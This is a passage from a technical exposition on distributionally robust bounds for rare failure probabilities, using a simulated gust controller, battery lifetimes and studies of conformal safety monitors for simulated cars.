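The best order is √(ln(1/p)/0.05), or about 16.6, and its bound of 5.0 per million is close to the true failure probability. Higher orders give looser bounds because the radius has to keep growing to include the headwind. Hölder's inequality ignores the sequences that don't fail, which loosens its bound at low orders. The coin formula from earlier also applies, since Rényi divergence is an increasing function of an f-divergence. At order 2 it gives 330 per million, compared with 1,050 from Hölder's inequality, and at order 16.6 the two bounds are almost equal.

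The tight bound relies on an assumption about gust sequences nobody has seen. For this headwind, the average of L^16.6 under the simulator comes mostly from flights whose gusts sum to about 53, which is beyond the failure boundary. If the assumption is wrong, the bound can fail badly. The gusts with a correlation of 0.01 have infinite Rényi divergence at every order above 2.01, so no ball of order 16.6 includes them, and under them the controller fails 380 times per million. Even a correlation of 0.0007 puts gusts outside every ball of that order. Requiring gusts to be independent across time would exclude such weather outright, but that is also a strong assumption. The best Hölder bound that covers the correlation of 0.01 uses an order near 1.95 and gives about 2,100 failures per million.

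Birrell and colleagues also compared Rényi-type bounds with KL bounds. The KL bounds were tighter for ordinary events, and each Rényi-type bound became tighter only when the event was rare enough. Birrell and colleagues suggest computing both and using the smaller, since neither takes much computation.

### Starting from a stated tail error

Few engineers have an opinion about the sixteenth moment of a likelihood ratio. Birrell and colleagues let the modeller begin with something more tangible, the function G(t) = P(L ≥ t), which records how much of the nominal model's probability lies where the alternative is at least t times as dense. G determines the Rényi divergence of every order above 1, through

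$$\mathbb{E}_P[L^\alpha]=\alpha\int_0^\infty t^{\alpha-1}G(t)\,dt.$$

The ambiguity set then contains every model whose Rényi divergences are all at most the ones that G implies. One of their templates lets G fall like a power of t:

$$G(t)=(t/t_0)^{-1/(1-t_0)}\quad\text{for } t>t_0,\qquad 0<t_0<1.$$

If the nominal model is exponential, this template produces another exponential whose rate is t₀ times the original. The set also contains every model whose density lies between the nominal density and the template's at every point.

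They applied this to the 124 lithium-ion battery lifetimes. They fitted a gamma distribution and bounded the average of 1/T, where T is the number of charge cycles a battery survives. That average depends heavily on early failures. The KL bound does not apply, because the average of e^{c/T} is infinite for every positive c. They chose the power-law template because it lets the density fall more slowly than the fitted density as T approaches zero. A bootstrap estimate put the KL divergence between the data and the fit at about 0.074, which sets t₀ to about 0.70. The fitted model gives an average of 0.00153, and no model in the set gives more than 0.00194. A second template, based on widening a normal distribution, gave a bound of 0.00198.

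The robust figure is 27% above the nominal one, but it is for the average of 1/T, which is not a rare-event probability. With the same template around any simulator, the bound for an event of nominal probability one in a million is about 140 per million. One model in the set reaches 63 per million, so the bound is at most about 2.2 times the worst case over the set. A KL ball of about the same size allows roughly 9,000 per million.

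The template must match the kind of tail error that occurs. Suppose one battery in 1,000 has a manufacturing defect and dies on its first cycle. The average of 1/T rises to about 0.0025, well above the bound, and a sample of 124 batteries has an 88% chance of containing no defective ones. The correlated gusts also fall outside the power-law set, and they produce 380 failures per million, above the set's limit of 140.

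### Extrapolating the tail and allowing little beyond it

Deo does most of the modelling in the nominal model at the centre of the ball, rather than in the ball itself. The nominal model follows the data up to a level that enough observations exceed, and then follows a tail curve fitted to the largest observations. The curve is a power law for heavy tails. For light tails, Deo assumes that the negative logarithm of the tail probability grows like a power of the loss.

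Around this centre Deo puts an f-divergence ball with f growing faster than any polynomial, for example

$$f(t)=e^{t-1}-t.$$

This helps because setting p·f(q/p) equal to the radius r gives an inflation factor of about 1 + ln(r/p). At r = 0.1, the factor is 12.5 for a one-in-a-million failure and 19 for one in a billion. Deo's theorems concern the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases. As β shrinks, the worst-case value of this average grows at the same rate as the true one, for any radius in a fixed range. For light tails, the ratio of the two tends to 1. For heavy tails the guarantee is weaker, because only the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1.

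In the gust example, suppose there are enough recorded flights to estimate accurately the sums exceeded by one flight in 100 and one in 1,000, which are 23.3 and 30.9 if the simulator is right. Fitting the light-tail curve through these points and extending it to 47.53 gives a failure probability of 2.8 per million, about three times the true value. Taking the worst case over a ball of radius 0.1 around this fit gives a bound of 32 per million. If the recorded weather had a correlation of 0.01 between gusts, the same steps would give a centre of about 400 per million and a bound of 2,600, while the true probability would be 380. The centre changes with the recorded weather, unlike that of a ball around the original simulator.

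In Deo's experiments the method did well against the alternatives he tried:

- With a known heavy-tailed loss and β = 1%, the worst-case average was 1.1 times the true one. A chi-square ball around the same centre gave 1.9 times, and a chi-square ball around a fitted normal distribution gave 0.3 times.
- With samples of 500 from a heavy-tailed loss contaminated by a log-normal one, the bound covered the truth in 87% to 93% of trials. A 1-Wasserstein ball around the raw sample gave smaller values and covered it in only 60% to 70%.
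- On the Danish fire claims, Deo computed the bound from 30 overlapping windows of 200 claims each and compared it with the average over the full record. At β = 3%, the bound was below the chi-square one without underestimating the benchmark in 26 windows.
- On 5,982 days of returns for 48 American industry portfolios, the bound stayed above the benchmark in 27 of 30 windows. In those windows its excess over the benchmark was 30% to 50% smaller than the chi-square ball's.

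The real-data tests did not include a Wasserstein ball, so the case against it rests on theory and simulation. They also covered only moderately rare losses. The worst 3% of 200 claims is six, and the full record can serve as a benchmark only at levels where it contains plenty of claims. A simulated test used samples of 500 at β = 0.1%, a level so rare that the expected number of such losses in a sample is below one. Coverage stayed at about 90% or more for every radius and cut-off tried.

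The ball offers little protection if the tail changes shape past the last observation, because it excludes nearly all heavier tails. It even excludes every steady headwind, however light, because a headwind makes the average of e^L infinite. If the flight records came from a calm season and the controller later meets the headwind of 0.1 per gust, it fails 87 times per million, which exceeds the bound of 32.

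Jin and colleagues give a related rule for choosing f. They work out when the worst-case value of a risk measure is finite, which depends jointly on f, the nominal tail and how sharply the measure responds to extreme losses. For the average of the worst losses, the worst case over a KL ball is infinite around a log-normal model, whose tail falls faster than any power law, as well as around the heavy-tailed models that Deo considered. Failure probabilities cannot exceed 1, so their worst case is always finite, and this test cannot rule out a ball that is too wide to give a useful bound. The test matters when the severity of a crash counts as well as its frequency.

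### Separate limits for rare and common outcomes

In a single divergence ball, a small divergence can be enough to move probability from ordinary flights to failing ones. A modeller can prevent this by directly limiting the total probability of rare outcomes and using a divergence ball for the rest of the distribution.

*Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (Caunhye and Alem, 2021) models common and rare events separately in disaster relief planning. The planner lists past events and marks some as rare. A divergence ball constrains the probabilities of the common events, and a Poisson model with an uncertain mean gives upper and lower limits on the probabilities of the rare ones. In a case study on 18 years of Brazilian floods and landslides, Caunhye and Alem report better and more stable decisions than with moment-based, Wasserstein or f-divergence sets, which led to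 overpreparing for the rare disasters.

Their numerical limits would not suit a flight controller. With ten rare events, the upper limit on the probability assigned to them is 12.5%. They also treat all rare events as equally likely because they think nobody can rank such disasters. If one is much more likely than the others, the plan gives it too little weight.

The general structure transfers better than the numbers. In the simulator, the gusts sum to more than 30 in 1.35 flights per thousand. Suppose 10,000 real flights include 13 such sums, so that the real rate is below 2.1 per thousand with 95% confidence. Among those extreme flights the simulator has one failure in about 1,350. If the modeller now allows a KL ball of radius 0.05 around the simulator's distribution of extreme flights only, the failing share rises to at most 2.1%, and

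$$q^*\approx 0.0021\times 0.021\approx 43\ \text{per million},$$

compared with 6,400 for a KL ball of the same radius around the whole simulator.

This result assumes that the simulator is roughly right about how extreme flights differ among themselves, and 13 records provide little evidence about that. If the assumption is wrong, the failure rate would be at most 2,100 per million, the rate if every extreme flight failed. That figure is based on counted flights. The KL ball inside the extreme region still gives a loose bound for very rare failures, falling only to about 13 per million for the one-in-a-billion controller.

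### Assuming a shape for the tail

Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, drop the nominal tail and assume only that the density beyond some threshold is convex, meaning that it falls ever more slowly, as the tails of most standard distributions do. They look for the convex tail that fits the data below the threshold and makes the event of interest as likely as possible. Since the calculation needs estimates only from the part of the distribution where data are plentiful, the final bound can include the confidence limits of those estimates.

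With the threshold for the gust sum at 30, the probability beyond it, 1.35 per thousand, and the density and slope there must be estimated from the data. A straight line with that density and slope reaches zero at a sum of 33.3, and the area under it is 0.74 per thousand. A convex density can't go below this line, so at least that much probability must lie between 30 and 33.3. The remaining 0.61 per thousand can lie arbitrarily far out, spread thinly over a very long tail, so the worst-case failure probability is about 610 per million.

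That figure is the same for every controller whose failure boundary lies beyond 33.3, including the one-in-a-billion version. Lam and Mottet prove that the worst-case tail is always, in a sense, either extremely light or extremely heavy, and it is extremely heavy when the failure boundary is distant. Raising the threshold to 40 lowers the bound to 15 per million, but the engineers then need to know the density and its slope at a level that only 32 flights in a million exceed.

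Bai, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation*, also consider the weaker assumption that the density never rises. They add conditions on the density at the threshold, and on its slope in the convex case, because without them the worst case can be unrealistically pessimistic. The weaker assumption alone does not help for the gust controller, because the density could drop almost to zero just past the threshold, and nearly all 1,350 flights per million could then fail.

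Assuming convexity roughly halves the bound at a threshold of 30. A second hump in the wind distribution, perhaps from thunderstorms, would violate that assumption. The true failure rate could then be as high as 1,350 per million, but no higher if the count of sums above 30 is right.

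## What changes when disturbances act over many time steps?

Under the worst-case weather in the KL ball around the gust simulator, 99.4% of flights look normal. On the other 0.64%, the gusts average almost half a standard deviation, always in the harmful direction, which would almost never happen if gusts were independent. The ball contains this worst case because it allows any kind of dependence between the 100 gusts, including weather models in which a flight's failure is already determined at take-off.

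A modeller often knows more than that about how one gust relates to the next. There are three common ways to build the ambiguity set for a 100-step episode:

- A *whole-sequence ball* surrounds the joint distribution of all 100 gusts and places no limit on how they depend on each other. Every ball so far has been of this type.
- *Per-step balls* surround the distribution of each single gust. A fictitious adversary chooses a distribution from the ball at every step, after seeing how the flight has gone so far.
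- An *independent-steps set* assumes that one unknown distribution, from a ball around the simulator's single-gust distribution, generates all 100 gusts independently.

### How radii add up over an episode

To compare these sets, we need to convert a radius for one step into a radius for the whole flight. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its gusts, each conditional on the earlier ones. The log likelihood ratio of the sequence is therefore a sum over steps. Averaging it under Q gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence,

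$$D(Q\|P)=\sum_{t=1}^{100}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[D(Q_t\|P_t)\big],$$

where Q_t is the distribution of gust t given the earlier gusts, and P_t is the simulator's distribution for that gust. If Q also draws its gusts independently from one distribution, the total is 100 times the KL divergence of a single step. The headwind of 0.1 per gust has a divergence of 0.005 per step and 0.5 per flight.

If every Q_t lies within 0.0005 of the simulator, the whole sequence lies within 0.05, so the whole-sequence ball of radius 0.05 contains every model that the per-step balls allow. The per-step set in turn contains every model in the matching independent-steps set, since the adversary may choose the same distribution at each step. The worst-case failure probability over the per-step set is therefore at least as high as over the independent-steps set and at most as high as over the whole-sequence ball.

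Confusing a per-step radius with a radius for the whole flight is a serious mistake. With a radius of 0.05 at every step, the set includes a steady headwind of 0.32 per gust, under which the controller fails on 5.6% of flights.

Rényi divergences also add over independent steps. Chi-square divergence compounds, because 1 + χ² multiplies across steps. For the headwind of 0.1, a chi-square divergence of 0.01005 per step becomes 1.72 over the flight.

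For Wasserstein distances the rule depends on how the modeller measures distance between sequences. The squared straight-line distance between two sequences is the sum of the squared changes to each gust. If both models have independent steps, the cheapest plan treats each gust separately, so

$$W_2^2(Q,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{100}W_2^2(Q_t,P_t).$$

No plan can have a lower transport cost, because restricting it to any single gust gives a transport plan for that gust. If the adversary reacts to earlier gusts, the right-hand side is still an upper bound when each term is replaced by its largest possible value. Over 100 steps, a 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.01 per step therefore gives a radius of 0.1 for the whole flight, which is ten times the per-step radius rather than a hundred times.

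### Requiring independent steps

Suppose the total KL budget for the flight is 0.05. The whole-sequence ball gives q* ≈ 0.0064, or 6,400 failures per million.

The worst case reaches that figure because, by the chain rule, the budget limits the average divergence over all flights. The worst-case model can therefore use little divergence on most flights and much more on a few. A headwind strong enough to make failure likely, about 0.475 per gust, adds a divergence of 0.113 per step, which is 226 times the 0.0005 each step would get if the budget were spread evenly.

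With independent, identically distributed gusts, every step gets the same 0.0005. If only the mean gust may shift, the worst case is again a headwind of about 0.03, which gives 4.6 failures per million.

But the independent-steps set also contains distributions with other shapes. In one of them, each gust has a probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ of being a jump that averages 55 standard deviations, and otherwise follows the simulator. About one flight in 30,000 contains a jump, and nearly four-fifths of those flights fail, so the controller fails at least 25 times per million flights.

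Independence restricts only how gusts relate to each other, so it still allows these jumps, and a single jump can make the controller fail on its own. KL divergence barely restricts them either. The log likelihood ratio of a jump is about 1,500, but KL multiplies it by the jump's tiny probability, and the product is only 0.0005.

The same thing happens with Wasserstein distance. When the steps are independent and each has a 2-Wasserstein radius of 0.01, rare jumps make the controller fail at least 3.5 times per million. The rate is 1.6 per million for a steady headwind and 3,300 per million for the whole-sequence ball.

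To exclude the jumps, the modeller has to assume something about individual gusts. If no gust can exceed ten standard deviations, the worst case over the independent-steps KL set falls to about 5 per million. A Rényi ball of order 2 at each step also excludes the jumps, because it bounds the average squared likelihood ratio, and that ratio is extremely large for a jump of 55 standard deviations.

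### What Blanchet, Dolan and Lam found

The whole-sequence problem is easy to solve because its set of disturbance models is convex, meaning any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. Requiring the disturbances to be independent across time steps breaks this property. For example, if a coin toss before take-off chooses between calm and windy weather, the gusts are independent within each kind of weather but not in the mixture, because an early strong gust is evidence that the day is windy.

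Blanchet and colleagues get around this with large-deviations theory, which studies how fast the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the number of steps n grows. If every step follows a distribution H, the probability that the average reaches a level a above its mean shrinks roughly like e^{−n·I_H(a)}, where the *rate* is

$$I_H(a)=\sup_\theta\big\{\theta a-\log \mathbb{E}_H[e^{\theta X}]\big\}.$$

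For the simulator's gusts and a = 0.4753, the rate is a²/2, or 0.113. Their second theorem says that the worst case over a set 𝒫 of single-step distributions is governed by the smallest rate in the set:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\max_{H\in\mathcal P}P_H\!\left(\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n}{n}\ge a\right)=-\min_{H\in\mathcal P}I_H(a).$$

This replaces a search over models of the whole sequence with a convex search over distributions for one step. The theorem gives only the exponent, but an inequality in the proof bounds the worst-case probability by 2e^{−n·min I_H(a)} for every n.

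They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, the nominal distribution at each step was the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses, while the true coin landed heads 55% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.05 per step. The rare event was an average of more than 8 heads per step, over up to ten steps. At ten steps, its probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ under the nominal model and 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ under the true one. For a whole-sequence ball with the matching total radius of 0.5, the coin equation gives 0.028, more than 600,000 times the true probability.

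In the second simulation, each step was a whole number from 1 to 10 with arbitrarily assigned probabilities. Blanchet and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 300 draws and used the estimate as the nominal model, with a KL radius of about 0.02 per step. They followed the event for up to 40 steps. In both simulations, the bound that required independent, identically distributed steps was much closer to the true probability than the whole-sequence bound.

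They also point out that if a modeller ignores independence, using only the KL constraint on the sequence, and estimates the nominal distribution from data, the sample size needed to estimate the rare probability accurately grows exponentially with n.

The improvement in these simulations depends partly on their bounded outcomes. No step could produce more than 10, so a single jump could push the average past 8 by itself only over very few steps. The theorem requires a positive rate for every distribution in the set. A KL ball around the normal gust distribution breaks that condition because it contains heavy-tailed distributions whose rate is zero, so the worst case no longer falls exponentially.

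In the gust example, if the flight lasts 200 steps and the controller still fails at an average gust of 0.4753, the nominal failure probability drops from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹¹. With the same per-step radius, rare jumps still cause about 14 failures per million, roughly half as many as before.

### The per-step set as a game

Per-step balls allow a worst case that reacts to the flight. We can calculate it by working backward from the end. Let v_t(s) be the highest probability of failure when the first t gusts sum to s. After the last gust, v₁₀₀(s) is 1 if s exceeds 47.53 and 0 otherwise. Before that,

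$$v_t(s)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[v_{t+1}(s+w)\big],$$

where 𝓑 is the ball around the distribution of one gust. The worst-case failure probability for the flight is v₀(0).

At the last gust, the coin formula gives the worst-case failure probability. If the sum stands at 45, the last gust must exceed 2.53, which has a nominal probability of 0.0057. A KL radius of 0.0005 raises the worst-case probability to 0.0082. If the sum stands at 0, the nominal probability is about e^{−1134}, and the same radius raises it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, entirely by making one very large gust more likely. At earlier steps, v_{t+1} can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the coin formula no longer applies and each state needs its own small optimization.

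A rough calculation of the whole recursion gives 35 to 40 failures per million when the total KL divergence is at most 0.05.

| Models allowed | Worst-case failures per million |
|---|---|
| Any distribution of the whole sequence | 6,400 |
| Per-step balls, chosen after seeing the sum so far | roughly 35 to 40 |
| One distribution, independent steps | at least 25 |
| One distribution, independent steps, no gust beyond 10 standard deviations | about 5 |
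| One steady headwind | 4.6 |

Reacting to the flight helps the adversary only a little here, because failure depends on the sum of the disturbances and jumps already cause most of the failures. Capping the divergence at every step causes the large drop in the worst-case failure probability, because it prevents the adversary from saving its budget for a few flights.

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, uses this recursion to design controllers as well as evaluate them. At each step, one player picks the control action to keep the system in a safe region, and the other then picks the disturbance distribution to drive it out. The second player must choose from an ambiguity set that limits the disturbance's range, mean and covariance. Yang proves that, under mild conditions, the best controller needs only the current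 state and the time, and doesn't need to randomize. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method suits small systems better than a simulated humanoid.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, replace the moment limits with a Wasserstein ball around a finite list of disturbances. They also cover tasks in which the system must reach a target without leaving the safe region. As in the insurer's example, a penalty on distance makes the search over distributions easier at each state, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. To avoid this growth, they propose a method for safety tasks that needs less computation and searches for a function that certifies a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

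Yang's design needs bounded disturbances for its dual calculation, and the design of Chen, Li and colleagues needs them throughout. The bound also limits how far a jump can go.

### Letting the adversary choose separately in every state

Backward recursion works only if the adversary's choice at one step does not restrict its choice at another. The literature on *robust Markov decision processes* calls this assumption *rectangularity*. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, the adversary chooses those probabilities from a given set. The set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state independently of its choices for other states.

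*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why rectangularity is useful. With a fixed agent and a rectangular set, finding the worst case is an ordinary decision process in which the adversary acts by choosing transition probabilities, so standard algorithms can solve it. Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed agent is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof shows that such an evaluation could determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

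The drawback of rectangularity is that the adversary can behave inconsistently. Consider a controller that fails in both strong headwinds and strong tailwinds, with the same total p of one in a million. Suppose the wind sensor has a steady error equivalent to a gust of 0.03 in an unknown direction. In either direction, the controller fails about 2.5 times per million. A per-step adversary with the same limit on the mean can push forward whenever the sum so far is positive and backward whenever it is negative. The controller then fails about 4.5 times per million, but no fixed sensor fault could produce this pattern of errors.

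A modeller can get the worst case of a rectangular set without intending to. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can change its choice over time and sees the current state first, any links the modeller imposed between states don't affect the worst case, which is the same as for the smallest rectangular set containing the original one.

The adversary's knowledge of the agent's action also matters when the agent randomizes or when engineers are choosing between actions. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust RL*, Li, Wang and Si (2026) contrast a separate budget for every action with a single budget shared by all actions in a state. In their example, a shop decides how much stock to order. Customer demand is an outside shock common to all possible orders, so it makes little sense to give the adversary a full budget against each order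 separately. For a trained, deterministic agent, the state already determines the action, so the two kinds of budget are equivalent.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) offers a compromise between letting parameters vary freely across states and linking them strictly. Each state's parameters may take any value in their set, but only a limited number of states may deviate from the nominal model. In one of the two versions it studies, the calculation stays tractable even when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are uncertain.

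### Which set fits which situation

A steady calibration error is a single unknown number that stays constant throughout the flight, so the tester can try a grid of values and report the highest failure rate. The general hardness result does not prevent this. For a headwind-equivalent error of up to 0.03 per gust, the highest rate is 4.6 per million, and any of the larger sets would overstate the risk.

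If the noise has an unknown shape but comes from the same source throughout, such as electronic noise in one sensor, the independent-steps set fits, preferably with a limit on the size of a single reading. Engineers may still prefer per-step balls because they are easier to compute with. Chen, Li and colleagues describe their game, in which the adversary can change the distribution between steps, as a conservative substitute when the distribution is unknown but fixed. Requiring the adversary to keep one distribution would merge all the steps into one very large problem.

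A slow weather system makes the gusts dependent, so the independent-steps set excludes it. Per-step balls can exclude it too. Suppose the correlation between gusts is 0.01 and the gusts sum to 25 halfway through a flight. The next gust then has a mean of about 0.17 and a KL divergence from the simulator of 0.014, which is 28 times the per-step radius of 0.0005. More extreme flights lead to larger shifts, so no finite per-step KL radius covers this weather, but a whole-sequence ball of radius 0.15 does.

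Data for a whole-sequence ball must come from whole episodes. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) builds a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of complete trajectories, using independently recorded trajectories. A hundred recorded flights containing 10,000 gusts in total then count as 100 observations. The controller's feedback changes the trajectories, so both the centre and the radius of the ball depend on the controller.

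Per-step balls describe an opponent who reacts, such as another drone that watches the agent and chooses its next move accordingly. Such an opponent can realistically switch direction, so a set with independent steps could badly understate the risk. A whole-sequence ball also allows reactions but limits only their average divergence, so it is the better choice if the opponent behaves normally on most flights and attacks on a few. Per-step balls require every move to stay close to the nominal model, whatever the state of the flight. A determined opponent may lie outside any ball that a modeller would think plausible.

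## How large should the ambiguity set be?

Every bound so far has used an assumed radius. The KL radius of 0.05 and the Wasserstein radius of 0.1 were round numbers, yet for a very safe controller the radius largely determines the bound. Engineers can derive the radius from the amount of data, from a measured gap between simulator and reality, or from what a statistical test could detect. Instead of choosing a radius, they can also report the largest one at which the bound is still acceptable.

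### Making the ball contain the truth

As engineers record more flights, the distribution of the recordings approaches the true one. If they know how fast it does so, they can draw a ball around it large enough to contain the true distribution with a stated confidence. At that confidence, the worst-case failure probability over the ball is an upper limit on the real one, for every possible agent at once.

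*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the expected Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions. With N independent recordings in d dimensions, the expected 1-Wasserstein distance shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2) when d is 1, but the guaranteed rate is only N^(−1/d) when d is above 2. Heavy tails add a second term, which *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates as N^(−(k−1)/k) for a distribution with a finite k-th moment. With k = 1.5, this term slows the guaranteed rate to N^(−1/3) even in one dimension.

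Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, turn a companion result into a radius. To contain the truth with confidence 1 − β, they set

$$r_N=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

when N is large enough and d is not 2. The constants depend on the dimension and on the true distribution's tails, which the theorem requires to fall at an exponential rate or faster. The engineer therefore has to assume something about the tail in order to get protection against errors in it.

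A gust sequence has 100 dimensions, so halving this radius takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many flights. The radius is also too large to be useful. Among 10,000 recorded flights, the one nearest to a new flight is typically about 11 away, so the 1-Wasserstein distance from the recordings to the true distribution is at least about 11. An average flight is only 4.75 from failure. A ball large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains one under which every flight fails, so q* = 1. A million recordings would reduce the typical distance to the nearest recording only to about 10.

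A tester who knows that only the sum of the gusts matters can work in one dimension. The empirical distribution of 10,000 recorded sums typically lies about 0.013 standard deviations from the true distribution. Even a ball of that radius around the simulator gives q* ≈ 0.0066. If none of the 10,000 sequences makes the controller fail, the binomial limit is 0.0003, more than 20 times lower. It is lower because it concerns one event, while the ball has to cover every event that might matter to any agent.

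Van Parys and Zwart avoid some of this waste by requiring only that the worst case exceed the true average, not that the ball contain the true distribution. For Wasserstein balls and suitable losses, the radius can then shrink like N^(−1/2) in any dimension, if the tails are light. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn likewise warn that their formula gives a larger radius than necessary, partly because the worst case can exceed the true average even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They advise tuning the radius by bootstrapping or by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data. This works for ordinary losses, but for a one-in-a-million failure, 10,000 held-out flights will almost certainly contain no failures, so a radius of zero would pass.

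For f-divergences, the first problem is that a KL ball around the empirical distribution of a finite set of recordings never contains a continuous true distribution. Such a distribution gives every recorded sequence probability zero, so all its probability lies on sequences that are not in the recordings. Chi-square balls fail in the same way. The total variation distance between the empirical and true distributions is 1, its maximum, so a total variation ball large enough to contain the true distribution contains every distribution.

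Sorting the outcomes into a fixed number of bins removes the difficulty. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, use a classical result for m bins and N observations. The divergence between the true bin probabilities and the observed frequencies, multiplied by 2N/f″(1), follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom as N grows. So they set

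$$r=\frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where the last factor is the level that such a variable exceeds with probability α. With 20 bins, 10,000 flights and 95% confidence, the KL radius is 0.0015.

This rule requires many observations in every bin, and a rare failure bin has few or none. If one of the 20 bins is the gust controller's failure event, it will be empty in 99% of samples of 10,000 flights. When it is empty, every distribution in the KL ball gives failure zero probability, so the nominal 95% confidence set contains the true distribution at most 1% of the time.

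### Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

Centring the ambiguity set on the simulator's distribution avoids an empty failure bin, because the simulator assigns failure a positive probability. The radius then has to cover the distance between the simulator's distribution and that of the real weather, and engineers must estimate this distance from samples.

Suppose the engineers sort 100 real flights into 20 bins that the simulator makes equally likely. Even if the simulator is perfect, chance differences in the counts produce an estimated total variation distance of about 0.17. Finer bins raise this error towards 1. Coarser bins reduce it but can hide real differences, because merging outcomes never increases the total variation distance (the data processing inequality). The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and the engineers cannot tell which.

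KL estimates from a short flight log can also be too low, because nearly all the divergence of a two-level worst case comes from failing sequences, which the log may not contain.

The ambiguity set must also allow for measurement error, because nobody observes a gust directly. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2024), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, study a linear system whose state is visible only through noisy, partial measurements. They estimate the state in each of N independent runs and centre a Wasserstein ball on the estimates. One part of the radius accounts for the finite number of runs and shrinks as N grows. The other accounts for estimation error, and more runs do not remove an error that recurs in every run. The method also requires known limits on the measurement noise, for example from hardware specifications.

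*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) checked an assumed radius against measured distances. The study tested monitors for two simulated cars with learned controllers. One was a small car steering through a square hallway with 21 laser range readings, and the other was a race car on a two-lane track with traffic. At every time step, a monitor predicted how close the car would come to an obstacle over the next five steps, subtracted a margin for prediction error, and raised an alarm if the result was negative.

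*Conformal prediction*, the standard way to set this margin, picks a level that about 90% of past prediction errors stay below. Future errors should stay below it at about the same rate if they come from the same distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) extends this guarantee to every error distribution within a stated f-divergence of the original by using a stricter level, as Cauchois and colleagues did for classifiers. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) reports a test of this approach with a total variation radius of 0.142, chosen to cover the actual shift, in which only the robust monitor reached its 80% target.

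Lin and colleagues set their radius to the largest multiple of 0.01 below 0.1 that their calibration sets were big enough to support, rather than matching it to a shift. This gave 0.08 for the hallway car and 0.03 for the race car. The radius had to stay below 0.1 because, under total variation, it adds directly to the miss rate, and a 90% target allows a miss rate of at most 10%. After choosing the radii, they estimated the distance between the calibration errors and the errors during driving.

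| Conditions | Estimated distance | Coverage, standard method | Coverage, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway car, assumed radius 0.08 | | | |
| As in training | 0.142 | 92% | 41% |
| Three range readings missing | 0.169 | 89% | 39% |
| Five range readings missing | 0.209 | 88% | 37% |
| Noise up to 0.9 on readings | 0.251 | 74% | 36% |
| Noise up to 1.0 on readings | 0.243 | 72% | 37% |
| Race car, assumed radius 0.03 | | | |
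| One other vehicle, as in training | 0.159 | 83% | 52% |
| Up to two other vehicles | 0.308 | 72% | 43% |
| Up to three | 0.354 | 64% | 38% |
| Up to four | 0.378 | 65% | 37% |
| Up to five | 0.454 | 64% | 39% |

The estimated distance exceeded the radius in every row, including the two without any deliberate change. It also exceeded 0.1 in every row, so no admissible radius would have been large enough. Lin and colleagues conclude that, in practice, even "in-distribution" data may fall outside the radius.

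The distances under training conditions are limited evidence because the calibration sets contain only one error from each validation trajectory, about 61 for the hallway car and 10 for the race car. With so few points, sampling error could account for part of the 0.142 and 0.159 distances, as it does for the 0.17 in the gust example. Distances of 0.3 and above are harder to explain by sampling error.

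The robust method covered far fewer errors than the standard one in every row, which is puzzling. A positive radius should widen the margin, so on the same calibration data the robust method should cover at least as many errors. A shift larger than the radius can push coverage below 90%, but it cannot push the robust method's coverage below the standard one's, and Lin and colleagues give no other reason. The study therefore supports a warning about assumed radii, but its coverage figures don't measure how much damage an underestimated radius does.

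They also retrained the predictor on its own large errors, which changes the error distribution and therefore the distance. The distances fell to between 0.19 and 0.22 with extra traffic and rose to 0.37 and 0.32 with noisy range readings.

Their preferred monitor does not use a radius. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, so the average miss rate converges to the target however the distribution changes. With their settings, the average after T steps is within 181/T of the target, so getting within one percentage point can take 18,100 steps. For a target of one miss in 100,000, the method would need far longer, and it can correct a margin that is too narrow only after a miss.

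### Including every model the data cannot reject

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought worst-case control into economics, choose the radius by asking how often an analyst with the available data would pick the wrong model when choosing between the nominal model and the worst case. The *detection error probability* is the average of the probabilities of the two possible errors, picking the worst case when the nominal model is true and picking the nominal model when the worst case is true. If it is close to one half, the analyst can barely tell the models apart, and the worst case should be taken seriously. If it is close to zero, the analyst would already have detected the worst case if it were true. The modeller picks a level, such as 10%, and enlarges the set until the detection error probability for the worst-case model falls to that level.

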